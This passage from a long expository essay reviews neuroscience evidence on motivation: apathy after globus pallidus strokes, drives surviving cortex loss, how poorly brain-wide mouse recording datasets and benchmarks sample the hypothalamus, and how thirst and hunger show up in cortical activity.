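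*Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* summarises a proposal by the neurologists Levy and Dubois that apathy has three forms, each with different sites of damage. They link emotional apathy to the lower and inner prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, and cognitive apathy to the outer prefrontal cortex and the caudate nucleus. The third form, auto-activation deficit, follows damage on both sides to the inner part of the globus pallidus, the main outlet of the basal ganglia, or damage to the middle of the thalamus or the upper inner prefrontal cortex. The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, normally amplify a signal that helps the prefrontal cortex select a thought or action. According to *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, Levy and Dubois think that without this signal a person can still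 judge a situation emotionally, but the prospect of reward no longer prompts the behaviour needed to obtain it.

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes on both sides of his globus pallidus. His IQ and movements were normal, and he was not depressed. Before the strokes he had been outgoing, but now he asked no questions in conversation. He lost his job and did not apply for unemployment benefit. He had loved music, yet after moving flat he left his music system in its boxes because he "couldn't be bothered".

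The researchers measured his interest in reward with eye movements. In one task, he watched a light turn red, amber and green, and had to look at a target once it was green. The reward in pence fell with the delay, t, in milliseconds after green:

reward = 150 × e^(−t/100)

A glance 63 milliseconds after the light turned green, the typical time for a well-anticipated glance, earned about 80 pence. A glance at 248 milliseconds, the median for KD's responses after the light, earned about 13 pence. People need about 200 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement, so they could win the large sums only by starting during amber, at the risk of a 10-pence fine for going too soon. Healthy volunteers moved early on 42 per cent of trials, compared with 8 per cent for KD. Unlike the volunteers, he did not take more risks as the session went on.

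In the other task, the target appeared on the left or right, and only one side paid. There was no fine, so caution could not explain a poor result. The average time KD took to look at each side changed with treatment.

| | Side that paid (ms) | Side that did not (ms) | Difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 206 | 219 | 13 |
| KD, untreated | 235 | 236 | 1 |
| KD, an hour after one dose of levodopa | 211 | 238 | 27 |
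| KD, after 12 weeks on levodopa | 206 | 242 | 36 |
| KD, on ropinirole | 183 | 208 | 25 |

Levodopa is L-DOPA, the drug that revived the mice, and ropinirole acts directly on dopamine receptors. During his first 12 weeks on levodopa, KD became faster towards the paying side and slightly slower towards the other. Practice alone would not produce this pattern. The preference faded when he stopped levodopa for four weeks. On ropinirole he talked more freely, took an interest in events and found a job, and his score on an apathy scale fell from 8 to 4, the top of the normal range. Levodopa did not change the healthy volunteers' results.

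KD is one patient, and unlike the volunteers, he knew he was taking the drug and not a placebo. Still, the effect disappeared when the medication stopped and returned when it resumed, which is persuasive for a single case. It is less clear what he had lost, but the strokes seem to have damaged the route from reward to action and spared the source of his drives. Scans showed a normal dopamine supply to his striatum, and his hypothalamus was intact. He spent his days waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook, so he presumably still got hungry. KD therefore shows how much intelligence can survive when wanting is weak, but he is not an example of a person without drives.

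Most lesions are less selective than his. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient with strokes in both sides of the thalamus and in the right putamen, another part of the striatum. The strokes caused a lack of self-activation, poor planning and invented memories. Nobody can tell whether such a patient's knowledge survived.

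### Drives with little or no cortex

*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews experiments in which surgeons removed the entire cortex of rats. After the rats recover, a casual observer would not notice anything wrong with them in an ordinary cage. They eat, groom, swim, play and defend themselves. They mate, though with some steps missing or clumsy, and females that lost their cortex as newborns can raise pups to maturity. Their skilled movements suffer, but they do as well as intact rats on several learning tests. Cats whose cortex was removed in infancy can learn to choose the correct arm of a maze by sight.

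Merker adds that stimulating the midbrain and the region around the hypothalamus evokes complete, natural-looking actions, such as exploring or attacking, while stimulating higher or lower in the brain tends to evoke fragments of actions. He concludes that the upper brainstem can motivate and guide behaviour on its own, though he grants that some of the rats' behaviour also depends on the basal ganglia, which the surgeons leave in place. The rats have lost the detail and skill that the cortex adds, but they still learn, so they are not simply the opposite of KD, with wants and no knowledge.

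Children with hydranencephaly are the nearest human equivalent. Before birth, fluid replaces most of their cerebral hemispheres, usually because the arteries supplying them are blocked. The thalamus, basal ganglia and brainstem typically survive, sometimes along with part of the occipital lobe at the back of the cortex (*Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy*). Most die before birth. Survivors usually have poor vision, stiff or weak muscles, seizures and delayed mental development (*Hydranencephaly*).

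Merker joined an internet group for the children's parents, read more than 26,000 of its messages and in 2004 spent a week with five of the families at Disney World. In a passage quoted in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, he writes that the children were awake and responsive to their surroundings. He adds that this agreed with a report by Shewmon and colleagues, who examined four such children and judged all of them conscious. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* recounts others' observations that the children respond with different emotion to their main caregiver and to strangers. If so, they can learn to recognize people and care who is with them.

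This evidence is thin because parents who write to a support group and can take a child on a long trip are not a random sample, and they are more likely than a stranger to see a reflex as a response. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the brainstem keeps an animal awake but doubts that wakefulness amounts to experience. That dispute is about affect, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that drives can run without a cortex, which comes from the rats' eating, mating and care of their young.

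### Losing a part and never having had it

Massive damage to both sides of the cortex in an adult usually leads to a vegetative state, a far worse outcome than the one Merker describes in children who never had much cortex. He argues that adult brainstem circuits have come to rely on input from the cortex, so they fail too when the damage cuts it off. A lesion therefore also forces the rest of the brain to work in conditions it did not develop in. Adam and colleagues raise a similar possibility about KD, that his strokes may have unbalanced the signals between surviving parts of his striatum and that dopamine partly corrected this. A network trained only on cortical recordings would have no such imbalance, so if it lacked wants, that lack need not resemble apathy.

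KD had also spent some forty years wanting things before his strokes, and he learned about music because he loved it. His case shows that knowledge can outlast much of the motivation that led to it, but not that anyone could acquire such knowledge without motivation. A model trained on neural recordings would need less motivation of its own to learn, because researchers choose its data and the animals' wants have already shaped what their brains contain.

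Of these cases, the dopamine-deficient mice come closest to never having had a drive system, but they lacked only dopamine. The cells that detect hunger and the connections that lead to eating had developed normally, which is why one injection could get the mice eating within minutes. A model fitted only to the cortex would lack those cells and connections too, so a dopamine-like signal added to it would have no hunger signal to act on.

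## Which brain regions the large recording datasets cover

A model trained on neural recordings can learn about hunger and thirst cells only if the recordings include those cells or neurons that respond to them. The best-known mouse datasets now cover most of the brain, but they sample the hypothalamus only sparsely. A common objection to such models is that the large datasets come mostly from the cortex and hippocampus, which was roughly true a few years ago and is still true of some of the biggest datasets.

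*Towards a “universal translator” for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the field just before this change. The data for the two leading networks trained on spikes from many sessions came from about a dozen monkeys, all recorded in areas of cortex that control movement or sense touch. Zhang and colleagues trained their own model, MtM, on 26,376 neurons from 39 mice. The laboratories that made the recordings all placed their electrodes along the same track, through the secondary visual cortex, the hippocampus and the thalamus, so MtM, like OmniMouse, had no data from the hypothalamus.

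### The International Brain Laboratory map

Angelaki, Benson and colleagues (2025) report a much broader survey in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. It comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration whose members run the same experiment with the same equipment. Twelve of its laboratories trained 139 mice to look for a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turn a wheel to move it to the centre. A correct turn was rewarded with a drop of water, and a wrong one was followed by a burst of noise and a two-second wait.

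During the task the researchers recorded with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites. They made 699 insertions on a grid covering the left forebrain and midbrain and the right hindbrain and cerebellum. The probes passed through 279 brain areas. Software sorted the electrical pulses into 621,733 units. A unit is ideally one neuron, but it may mix the pulses of several. Only 75,708 units, about 12 per cent, passed strict tests for being single neurons. The main analyses used 62,857 of these, in the 201 regions that had at least 20 such neurons across two or more sessions.

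Grouping those 201 regions by the main divisions of the mouse brain atlas gives a fair test of the claim about cortex and hippocampus.

| Division | Regions analysed |
|---|---|
| Cortex (excluding olfactory areas) | 42 |
| Olfactory areas | 8 |
| Hippocampus and neighbouring areas | 11 |
| Cortical subplate, including part of the amygdala | 7 |
| Striatum, pallidum and related nuclei | 19 |
| Thalamus | 31 |
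| Hypothalamus | 6 |
| Midbrain | 21 |
| Hindbrain | 37 |
| Cerebellum | 19 |

The claim is wrong for this dataset. The cortex and hippocampus make up about a quarter of the list, slightly less than the midbrain and hindbrain. The neuron counts differ just as much from the old pattern. The analysis of choices used 2,613 neurons from one midbrain region, the midbrain reticular nucleus, while the analysis of the image used 819 from the primary visual cortex. Three midbrain regions together contributed about 4,600 neurons, and five hindbrain regions about 2,900.

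The claim that these datasets miss the drive systems is closer to right for the steering subsystem's most specialised parts. The six hypothalamic regions analysed are the medial and lateral preoptic areas, the lateral hypothalamic area, the perifornical nucleus, the parastrial nucleus and the zona incerta. They do not include the subfornical organ, the OVLT or the median preoptic nucleus, which are the first stages of the thirst circuit, or the arcuate nucleus, which contains the AgRP hunger neurons. The raw data may contain some neurons from these regions, but too few to analyse.

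The list also includes other structures that matter for drives, such as the nucleus of the solitary tract, which receives signals from the gut, and the paraventricular thalamus, one of the targets of the thirst circuit. It has two of the main sources of neuromodulators, the dorsal raphe nucleus and part of the substantia nigra. It omits the ventral tegmental area, a major source of dopamine, and the locus coeruleus, the main source of noradrenaline.

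Even where a probe reached a neuromodulatory nucleus, the recording does not identify which transmitter each neuron releases. An electrode picks up voltage pulses, and dopamine neurons are mixed with neurons that release other transmitters. The shape of the pulse sometimes hints at the cell type, but Angelaki and colleagues did not try to use it, and they make no claims about which neurons release which transmitter. A network trained on this data would receive the spikes of some dopamine neurons, but they would be unlabelled.

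### Reward signals and licking

The map contains a lot of reward-related activity. Angelaki and colleagues fitted a decoder to each region to test what could be read out from its activity.

| What the decoder had to predict | Regions where it succeeded, of 201 |
|---|---|
| Side on which the image appeared | 40 |
| Direction in which the mouse was about to turn the wheel | 172 |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 |
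| Whether the mouse received water or noise | 198 |

The lateral preoptic area of the hypothalamus was among the regions with the strongest results for both the upcoming choice and wheel speed. Deep structures are therefore active during a visual task, and training a network on the map could lead it to represent that activity.

The almost universal reward signal is harder to interpret because mice lick up the water they receive, and the researchers could not separate activity related to licking from activity that reflects the water's value. During reward delivery, activity in many areas oscillated together about ten times a second, closely tied to the licking. This rhythm was absent after errors. Angelaki and colleagues conclude that the effects of movement probably outweigh more abstract effects of reward. A network could therefore predict the activity of these neurons very well by learning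 when mice lick, without learning anything resembling a reward prediction error.

### Why a grid misses small nuclei

The researchers chose a grid so that where they recorded would not depend on earlier theories about which areas matter. The drawback is that large regions get more recordings than small ones. *Cell-type-specific microarray data and the Allen atlas* reports that the hypothalamus makes up 3.5 per cent of one half of the mouse brain and the midbrain 7.8 per cent.

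By the 2013 paper's figures, if the map had sampled neurons evenly, about 2,650 of its 75,708 well-isolated neurons would be in the hypothalamus, divided among dozens of nuclei.

A simplified calculation shows how hard this is on the smallest ones. If vertical probes enter the brain at regular spacing s, the expected length of probe inside a structure of volume V is

L = V / s²

Suppose the probes are half a millimetre apart. Each records along a little under 4 millimetres at a time and averages 108 well-isolated neurons, or about 28 per millimetre.

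| | Small nucleus | Large region |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter (assumed spherical) | 0.3 mm | 2 mm |
| Volume | 0.014 mm³ | 4.2 mm³ |
| Expected length of probe inside | 0.06 mm | 17 mm |
| Expected well-isolated neurons | 1 or 2 | about 470 |

The large region is less than seven times as wide as the small nucleus but yields about 300 times as many neurons. Covering the grid twice would still leave the small nucleus far below the threshold of 20, so an experimenter has to target it to record from it properly.

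Actual yields also vary by region. Angelaki and colleagues found single neurons harder to isolate in some regions than in others. Where small cells lie close together, their pulses overlap and the sorting software has trouble telling them apart. Neurons that rarely fire are also hard to isolate because they provide few pulses to sort.

Uneven sampling matters more in the hypothalamus than in the cortex. If Chen and Macosko are right that patches of cortex repeat largely the same cell types, a modeller can infer something about one patch from a few hundred neurons in another. A modeller can infer much less about the arcuate nucleus from a hundred neurons in the lateral hypothalamus, because the two regions have different cells and functions.

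The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a London institute that took part, announced the results in *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025). "Complete" is a reasonable description of how widely the probes sampled the brain, but the map contains well-isolated recordings from only about one in a thousand of the mouse brain's roughly 70 million neurons.

### Other datasets

The Mesoscale Activity Project is the other large electrode survey that modellers use. Andre and colleagues cite its main paper, published in *Cell* in 2024, among the brain-wide datasets. Mice heard a tone, waited, and then licked left or right for water. The researchers put several Neuropixels probes into each brain at once and aimed them at areas that exchange signals with the anterior lateral motor cortex, which helps plan the lick. The recordings cover much of the thalamus, striatum, midbrain and hindbrain.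 Modellers get simultaneous recordings from areas that work together, but the experimenters chose those areas for their role in movement, not thirst.

Modellers also work with small subsets of the brain-wide data. *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, for example, used eight areas from the International Brain Laboratory map, none of them in the hypothalamus.

Recordings from larval zebrafish cover more of the brain than those from any other vertebrate. At about a week old, the fish is nearly transparent, and its brain, with roughly 100,000 neurons, is small enough for a microscope to scan whole in about a second. Calcium imaging can therefore include the hypothalamus without researchers having to choose which nuclei to target. *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila* notes that whole-brain recordings in zebrafish and the worm *C. elegans* have shown movement-related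 activity even in areas once thought purely sensory.

*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* describes a network, fitted to data of this kind, that forecasts each neuron's probability of spiking from past activity and the stimuli the fish receives. On a fish not included in the training data, its mean absolute error was below 0.2, which is hard to judge without knowing how often the neurons fire. If they spiked in 10 per cent of time steps, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 0.1. The researchers also connected the network to a component that predicts behaviour, and used it to find patterns of activity that should produce a chosen action.

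Besides covering the hypothalamus, the recordings would have to include fish at different levels of hunger. Fish also differ from people in obvious ways.

### Recording from deep nuclei in people

Human datasets cover far fewer brain regions than the mouse map because clinical needs determine where the electrodes go. Surgeons searching for the source of epileptic seizures often place electrodes in the temporal lobe, so much of what researchers know about single human neurons comes from the hippocampus, the amygdala and nearby cortex. Brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis usually record from the motor cortex. During surgery for Parkinson's disease, doctors may record briefly from deep nuclei such as the subthalamic nucleus to confirm that they have found their target.

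Stimulation studies have placed electrodes in the human hypothalamus, but their contacts are typically a millimetre or more long, so they register the combined activity of many thousands of cells instead of individual spikes. To reach the hypothalamus, a needle must also pass through healthy tissue near major blood vessels. A bleed there can be fatal, so no ethics committee would approve a grid of 699 insertions.

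Functional MRI needs no surgery, but it measures small nuclei poorly. A typical scan divides the brain into cubes two or three millimetres wide. The human locus coeruleus is about two millimetres across, so a single cube can contain the whole width of the nucleus and some of the tissue around it. The brainstem also moves slightly with each heartbeat, and the large arteries around it add noise.

Researchers who train models on fMRI often discard the deep structures for these reasons, or because they are studying vision or language. The 2025 model by d'Ascoli and colleagues, for instance, predicts average activity in 1,000 patches of cortex. fMRI data are plentiful, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but more scanning will not help a model predict hypothalamic activity if the training target excludes it.

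| Dataset | Species | Method | Areas | Neurons | Hypothalamus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Brain Laboratory map | Mouse | Electrodes | 279 | 621,733 units, 75,708 well isolated | 6 of 201 analysed regions |
| Mesoscale Activity Project | Mouse | Electrodes | Areas linked to one motor area | Tens of thousands | Not a main target |
| MtM training data | Mouse | Electrodes | Visual cortex, hippocampus, thalamus | 26,376 | None |
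| OmniMouse training data | Mouse | Calcium imaging | Visual cortex | More than 2.3 million | None |
| Whole-brain zebrafish imaging | Larval zebrafish | Calcium imaging | Nearly all | Up to about 100,000 per fish | Included |
| Clinical recordings | Human | Electrodes | Mainly temporal lobe and motor cortex | Usually tens to hundreds per patient | Rare, seldom single neurons |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues' training data | Human | fMRI | 1,000 patches of cortex | No single neurons | None |

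### What BrainWideBench grades

Benchmarks influence what modellers try to make their models learn, within the limits of the dataset. BrainWideBench, which Andre and colleagues published in September 2026, is the broadest test so far of models trained on spikes from many regions. Models train on about 560 hours of recordings from 126 of the International Brain Laboratory's mice and are tested on the other 13. Most models first adjust to each new mouse using part of its session, because the recorded neurons differ between animals.

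The benchmark has three suites of tasks. One consists of the neural prediction tasks described earlier, forecasting and co-smoothing. In another, the model decodes eight facts about the trial or the mouse's behaviour, each from a one-second window. The table shows the scores of a simple linear decoder and of the best model. For the first five targets, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. For the last three, the score is accuracy averaged over the possible answers.

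| Target | One-second window | Linear decoder | Best model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licking rate | After water or noise | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Whisker movement | After the wheel starts to turn | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Wheel speed | After the wheel starts to turn | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Right paw speed | After the wheel starts to turn | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Left paw speed | After the wheel starts to turn | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 |
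| Contrast of the image | From 0.9 s before it appears to 0.1 s after | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Choice of left or right | Before the wheel starts to turn | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Reward | After water or noise | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

POYO+, a network pretrained on these same decoding tasks, had the best score on seven of the eight. On the eighth, whisker movement, a network trained separately on each session narrowly beat it. Reward and licking are the easiest targets to decode, and they occur in the same second of the trial. Because the two are closely associated in the map, the 0.90 for reward may depend heavily on signals from the mouse's tongue and jaw.

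In the remaining suite, the model classifies each neuron into one of ten broad brain divisions, including the hypothalamus. For each division, an F1 score combines the share of its neurons that the model finds with the share of the model's guesses for that division that are correct. The overall score, macro-F1, is the average across divisions, so the hypothalamus counts as much as the far larger cortex.

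The best method, NuCLR, which was designed to learn a stable description of each neuron, reached 0.65. Networks pretrained to predict behaviour or neural activity scored between 0.07 and 0.19. They were at some disadvantage because they had to learn their description of each new neuron from only part of the session. Even so, a network can evidently forecast spikes well without representing the difference between a hypothalamic neuron and a cortical one in an accessible way.

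The benchmark's three suites test whether a model can detect that water arrived, but not whether it can detect how thirsty the mouse was. A model could do well on every task even if it treated the first drop of the session the same as the five-hundredth.

The rules for selecting data also remove some of the evidence about drives. Sessions qualify only if the mouse completed at least 250 trials and got at least 90 per cent of the easiest ones right. Andre and colleagues drop any trial on which the mouse took more than ten seconds to start turning the wheel, because it may not have been engaged in the task. This is sensible for a study of decisions, but a mouse that no longer wants water is also likely to respond slowly or not at all. Angelaki and colleagues report that performance fell and responses slowed towards the end of sessions. They do not say why, but the mice could have been tired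 or no longer thirsty.

For decoding, the benchmark adjusts models on the first 60 per cent of each session's trials and tests them on the last 40 per cent, so any change in the mouse's state over the session makes the test harder. When Andre and colleagues tried the same split for forecasting and co-smoothing, scores dropped sharply. They attribute this mainly to electrodes shifting in the tissue and to errors in sorting spikes, and they switched to alternating five-minute blocks so that models are adjusted on data from both early and late in the session. Declining thirst might have caused part of the drop, but their comparison cannot separate its effect from that of moving electrodes.

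Researchers could add a rough measure of thirst to the benchmark without new recordings. The trial records show when each mouse earned water, so researchers could test how well a model estimates the amount the mouse has drunk so far. But this amount rises steadily through the session, and electrodes also drift with time, so a model could score well by detecting the drift. To rule this out, experimenters would have to vary thirst separately from time, for example by giving some mice water before the session.

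## What cortical recordings reveal about thirst and hunger

Allen and colleagues recorded mice as they went from thirsty to sated, a comparison the brain-wide benchmarks lack. In some sessions, they then used light to make the sated mice thirsty again. Their probes passed through many regions far from the thirst circuit, including ten areas of the cortex, so the results show how much of thirst can be detected without recording from the circuit itself.

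### The same smell in two states

Licking brought water after only one of the two smells, the Go odour, which the researchers used on two thirds of trials. They used the other, the No-Go odour, on the rest. The mice responded for 226 trials on average before stopping. The researchers then presented the same odours about 78 more times while the mice ignored them.

Each session used one probe, which recorded about 255 neurons at once. The 87 sessions in 21 mice yielded 23,881 units in 34 regions, including parts of the cortex, hypothalamus, thalamus, amygdala, striatum and midbrain. These regions did not include the visual cortex, which supplied all of OmniMouse's training data.

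In thirsty mice, the Go odour set off activity that began in smell-related areas within about 150 milliseconds and reached every recorded region by about 300. The first lick came at 860 milliseconds on average, so licking cannot have caused the early part of this activity. During the task, 54 per cent of the units changed their firing. In sated mice, the odour still caused a brief response in many regions, but not the sustained activity seen in thirsty mice.

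In the second or so before each odour, the firing of 8,395 units (35 per cent of the total) also correlated with whether the mouse was thirsty or sated. Of these, 4,584 fired less after the mouse had drunk its fill and 3,811 fired more. In many neurons, the change took only a few trials and then lasted for many minutes. Because the increases and decreases partly cancel, methods that average over thousands of neurons, such as fMRI, could miss much of the effect.

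A network that represented thirst would therefore predict about a third of these neurons better than one that did not. The gain would be modest, because most of the moment-to-moment variation in firing had causes other than the mouse's state, the odour or the mouse's behaviour. A regression by Allen and colleagues that included all three explained on average 17 per cent of the deviance in neurons that responded to the task and 6 per cent in the others.

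### Separating thirst from smell and licking

Thirst, the odour and licking all affect the same neurons, so Allen and colleagues needed a way to separate their effects. If a probe records 255 neurons, their firing rates at any moment can be treated as a point in a 255-dimensional space. The researchers looked for three directions, which they call modes, in this space. Each mode is the direction that best separates two kinds of trial during one part of the trial.

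| Mode | Trials it separates | Part of the trial | Share of task-related variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Thirsty from sated | The second before the odour | 19.6% |
| Cue | Go from No-Go, thirsty trials only | First half-second of the odour | 9.2% |
| Behaviour | Go from No-Go, thirsty trials only | The second around the reward | 20.1% |

The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from the other. Suppose there are only three neurons, with these invented firing rates before the odour:

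| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average when thirsty | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Average when sated | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference | 4 | −3 | 0 |

The difference has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). To score a new trial, a researcher multiplies each neuron's rate by its entry in this direction and adds the results. The thirsty average scores 5.2 and the sated average 0.2. A trial with rates of 7, 3 and 5 scores 3.8, which is 72 per cent of the way from sated to thirsty. The score separates the two states clearly, even though the mean rate across the three neurons hardly differs between them, at 5.0 for thirsty and 4.7 for sated.

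The Cue direction might still contain some of the State direction, in which case a thirsty mouse would score higher on both. The researchers therefore made the three directions perpendicular. The standard way to do this is to subtract the overlap:

cue′ = cue − (cue · state) × state

Here the dot again means multiply and add, and the State direction has length 1. In the mice, there was little overlap to remove. Before this step, the State direction was at 82 degrees to Cue and 84 degrees to Behaviour, where 90 degrees means no overlap. Cue and Behaviour overlapped more, at 65 degrees.

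The State score stayed high throughout thirsty trials, whichever odour came. It was highest at the start of the session and slightly lower in the middle. It fell about halfway to its sated level towards the end of the thirsty period, and dropped the rest of the way when the mouse stopped. On the rare trials when a thirsty mouse missed its reward, the Behaviour score fell but the State score did not, so State was not simply another measure of licking.

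The researchers also trained a decoder on each region to tell thirsty trials from sated ones using only activity from the second before the odour. In one session, the decoder for the olfactory areas scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Decoders did better than chance throughout the brain, even with only 20 neurons each. In sated mice, decoding of the odour itself fell close to chance in much of the brain but stayed accurate in the areas that first process smell.

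### Making sated mice thirsty again

To separate thirst from the passage of time, Allen and colleagues gave seven mice a light-sensitive channel in neurons of the subfornical organ, a structure that monitors the blood. They let each mouse drink until it was sated, then switched on the light. The mice resumed licking after 94 per cent of Go odours, compared with 97 per cent when they were naturally thirsty. They stopped again when the light went off.

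Activity across the brain changed along with the behaviour. Among neurons whose baseline firing had dropped as the mouse became sated, 67 per cent fired more under stimulation, and among those whose firing had risen, 71 per cent fired less. The State score returned to about its level near the end of the thirsty period, and the response to the Go odour spread through the brain again. Time alone can't explain this, because the thirsty pattern came back late in the session.

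The recovery differed between cortical areas. Decoders trained on natural thirst classified activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, agranular insula and secondary motor cortex as very likely thirsty, but still classified activity in the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex as sated. The researchers suggest that the latter two areas have access to a memory of recent drinking, or to signals from the body that the stimulation did not change. The comparison rests on few recordings: five in the medial prefrontal cortex, two each in the orbitofrontal cortex and agranular insula, and one in the retrosplenial cortex. If it holds up, a mouse can seek water while part of its cortex shows activity typical of satiety.

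Allen and colleagues think it likely that only some of the regions with this widespread activity are necessary for a task this simple. They also leave open whether the State mode is specific to thirst or reflects general arousal that hunger would also produce.

### Hungry and thirsty at once

One way to approach that last question is to make the two drives compete. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, deprived mice of both food and water and placed two spouts at equal distances from the mouth. One gave water and the other a salted liquid food, which mice refuse unless they are hungry. After a Go odour, the mouse received water or food depending on which spout it licked first.

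The mice chose food or water many times in a row, then switched abruptly to the other before fully satisfying the first need. The run lengths fit a process with roughly a 6 per cent chance of switching at each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Its last choice predicted the next one better than its relative hunger and thirst did.

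In the second before the odour, about 20 per cent of the neurons recorded with four simultaneous probes carried information about which spout the mouse would choose. General arousal does not easily explain this, since the mouse was aroused whichever spout it was about to choose. Some of these neurons were in frontal areas of the cortex, but regions of the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of this information overall. The mouse's small movements also predicted its choice, though less well than the neurons did.

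The neurons encoded the mouse's current goal, which is related to its needs but separate from them. A mouse could be slightly more hungry than thirsty and still be partway through a run of water choices. Ten-second bursts of light on thirst neurons sometimes made hungry mice switch from food to water and sometimes had no visible effect. When they did switch, the mice often kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

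Richman and colleagues reproduced this behaviour with a small mathematical model. The brain's goal is a point x that moves around a landscape with a valley for food and a valley for water:

change in x = −a × (slope at x) + b × (random noise)

The slope pulls the point towards the bottom of its valley, and noise occasionally pushes it over the ridge into the other valley. Hunger deepens the food valley, and each mouthful makes it a little shallower. The researchers fitted three numbers to the behaviour: the strength of the pull, the strength of the noise, and the weight of hunger and thirst relative to other needs. Simulated mice then matched real ones in the lengths of their runs, the effect of relative need and the inconsistent response to light.

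The researchers set the depths of the valleys by entering each mouse's initial hunger and thirst by hand. They had estimated these levels from how much the mouse went on to eat and drink before it stopped, not from neural recordings. To simulate the light, they added extra thirst. The model explains well how a given level of thirst affects a choice, but that level has to be supplied to it.

### The insular cortex

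If the cortex contains its own estimate of need, the insula is a good candidate for where, since it receives signals from the gut and other organs. Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, imaged insular neurons in hungry and thirsty mice as they ate or drank until sated. The slow background pattern of activity tracked the body's return to balance and did not follow changes in the animals' behaviour. When a cue for food or water appeared, the activity briefly shifted towards the pattern seen when the mouse was sated. The team interprets this shift as a prediction of the body's future state.

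They also used light to activate hunger or thirst neurons in the hypothalamus of sated mice. The background pattern in the insula still reflected the body's real condition. This agrees with Allen and colleagues' finding that the sated pattern persisted in the medial prefrontal cortex, but conflicts with their finding that activity in the agranular insula resembled that of a thirsty mouse during stimulation. The difference may come from the recording method or the part of the insula recorded, and two recordings are too few to settle it.

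Talpir and Livneh (2024), in *Stereotyped goal-directed manifold dynamics in the insular cortex*, used imaging data from whole sessions, from thirsty to sated, to estimate how many independent quantities were needed to describe the activity of the insular population. They found about six in both thirsty and hungry mice, and the activity patterns were also arranged similarly. In visual areas of hungry mice doing the same task, the number was higher and varied more between datasets, and the activity mainly followed the pictures on the screen.

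In thirsty mice, insular activity was most closely related to pupil size between trials, the total amount of water drunk so far, and whether the mouse succeeded in the trial and received water. The activity patterns for satiety and reward were distinct. A decoder trained on one mouse identified another mouse's rewarded trials 65 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 15 per cent by chance.

This is promising for anyone fitting a network to the insula, because what the network learned from one animal should partly carry over to others. But hungry and thirsty mice are also similar, so it would be hard to tell from the overall shape which need an animal had. Talpir and Livneh conclude that the common pattern reflects anticipation of a reward the animal is working for, not the reward's taste or the act of licking.

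### Licks before and after the water

Thirst also changes how strongly brain regions are coupled. In the preprint *Motivation-dependent communication between cortex and brainstem*, Machado, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied mice that licked to make water available and then licked to drink it. As the mice filled up, the first kind of lick disappeared quickly and the second faded more slowly.

The team recorded from the secondary motor cortex and from the motor region of the medulla, at the bottom of the brainstem. Medullary activity was more tightly timed to individual licks than cortical activity was. Activity in the two regions was more strongly correlated when animals licked to find water than when they licked to drink it. The team also manipulated neurons with light to test whether one region depended on the other, and their network models of several regions supported such a dependence.

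A network trained only on cortex would therefore have more information for predicting the licks a mouse makes to get water, which are the behaviour most sensitive to thirst, than for predicting the licks it makes while drinking. If all its training data came from very thirsty mice, it also could not learn that the link with the medulla weakens.

### Thirst and hunger in human scanners

Human studies cannot show single neurons in this way, but they do show changes in the cortex. Becker, Flaisch and colleagues (2017), in *From Thirst to Satiety*, asked 24 people to drink nothing for seven hours, then gave them 50 sips of water, 10 millilitres each, in an fMRI scanner. The volunteers held each sip in their mouths for ten seconds, swallowed, and rated their thirst and the water's pleasantness from 1 to 7. Average thirst fell from 5.5 over the first ten sips to 2.3 over the last ten, and average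 pleasantness fell from 5.8 to 3.0.

The response to water fell steadily in the anterior mid-cingulate cortex and the right posterior insula, but it also fell in regions with no obvious role in drinking. The left calcarine sulcus, which contains part of the primary visual cortex, had a correlation with thirst of 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the posterior insula. Correlation with thirst is therefore weak evidence that a region helps produce thirst. All ten regions the researchers list are in the cortex, so the hypothalamus is not among them.

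Thirst and pleasantness had a correlation of 0.98, so a network trained on such data could not separate drive from enjoyment, although Berridge's experiments in rats showed that the two are separable. Older studies reviewed by Becker and colleagues came closer to separating the brain's response to water from its response to the water's value. Taste areas responded to water whether or not people were thirsty, while the middle insula and the back of the orbitofrontal cortex responded only when they were.

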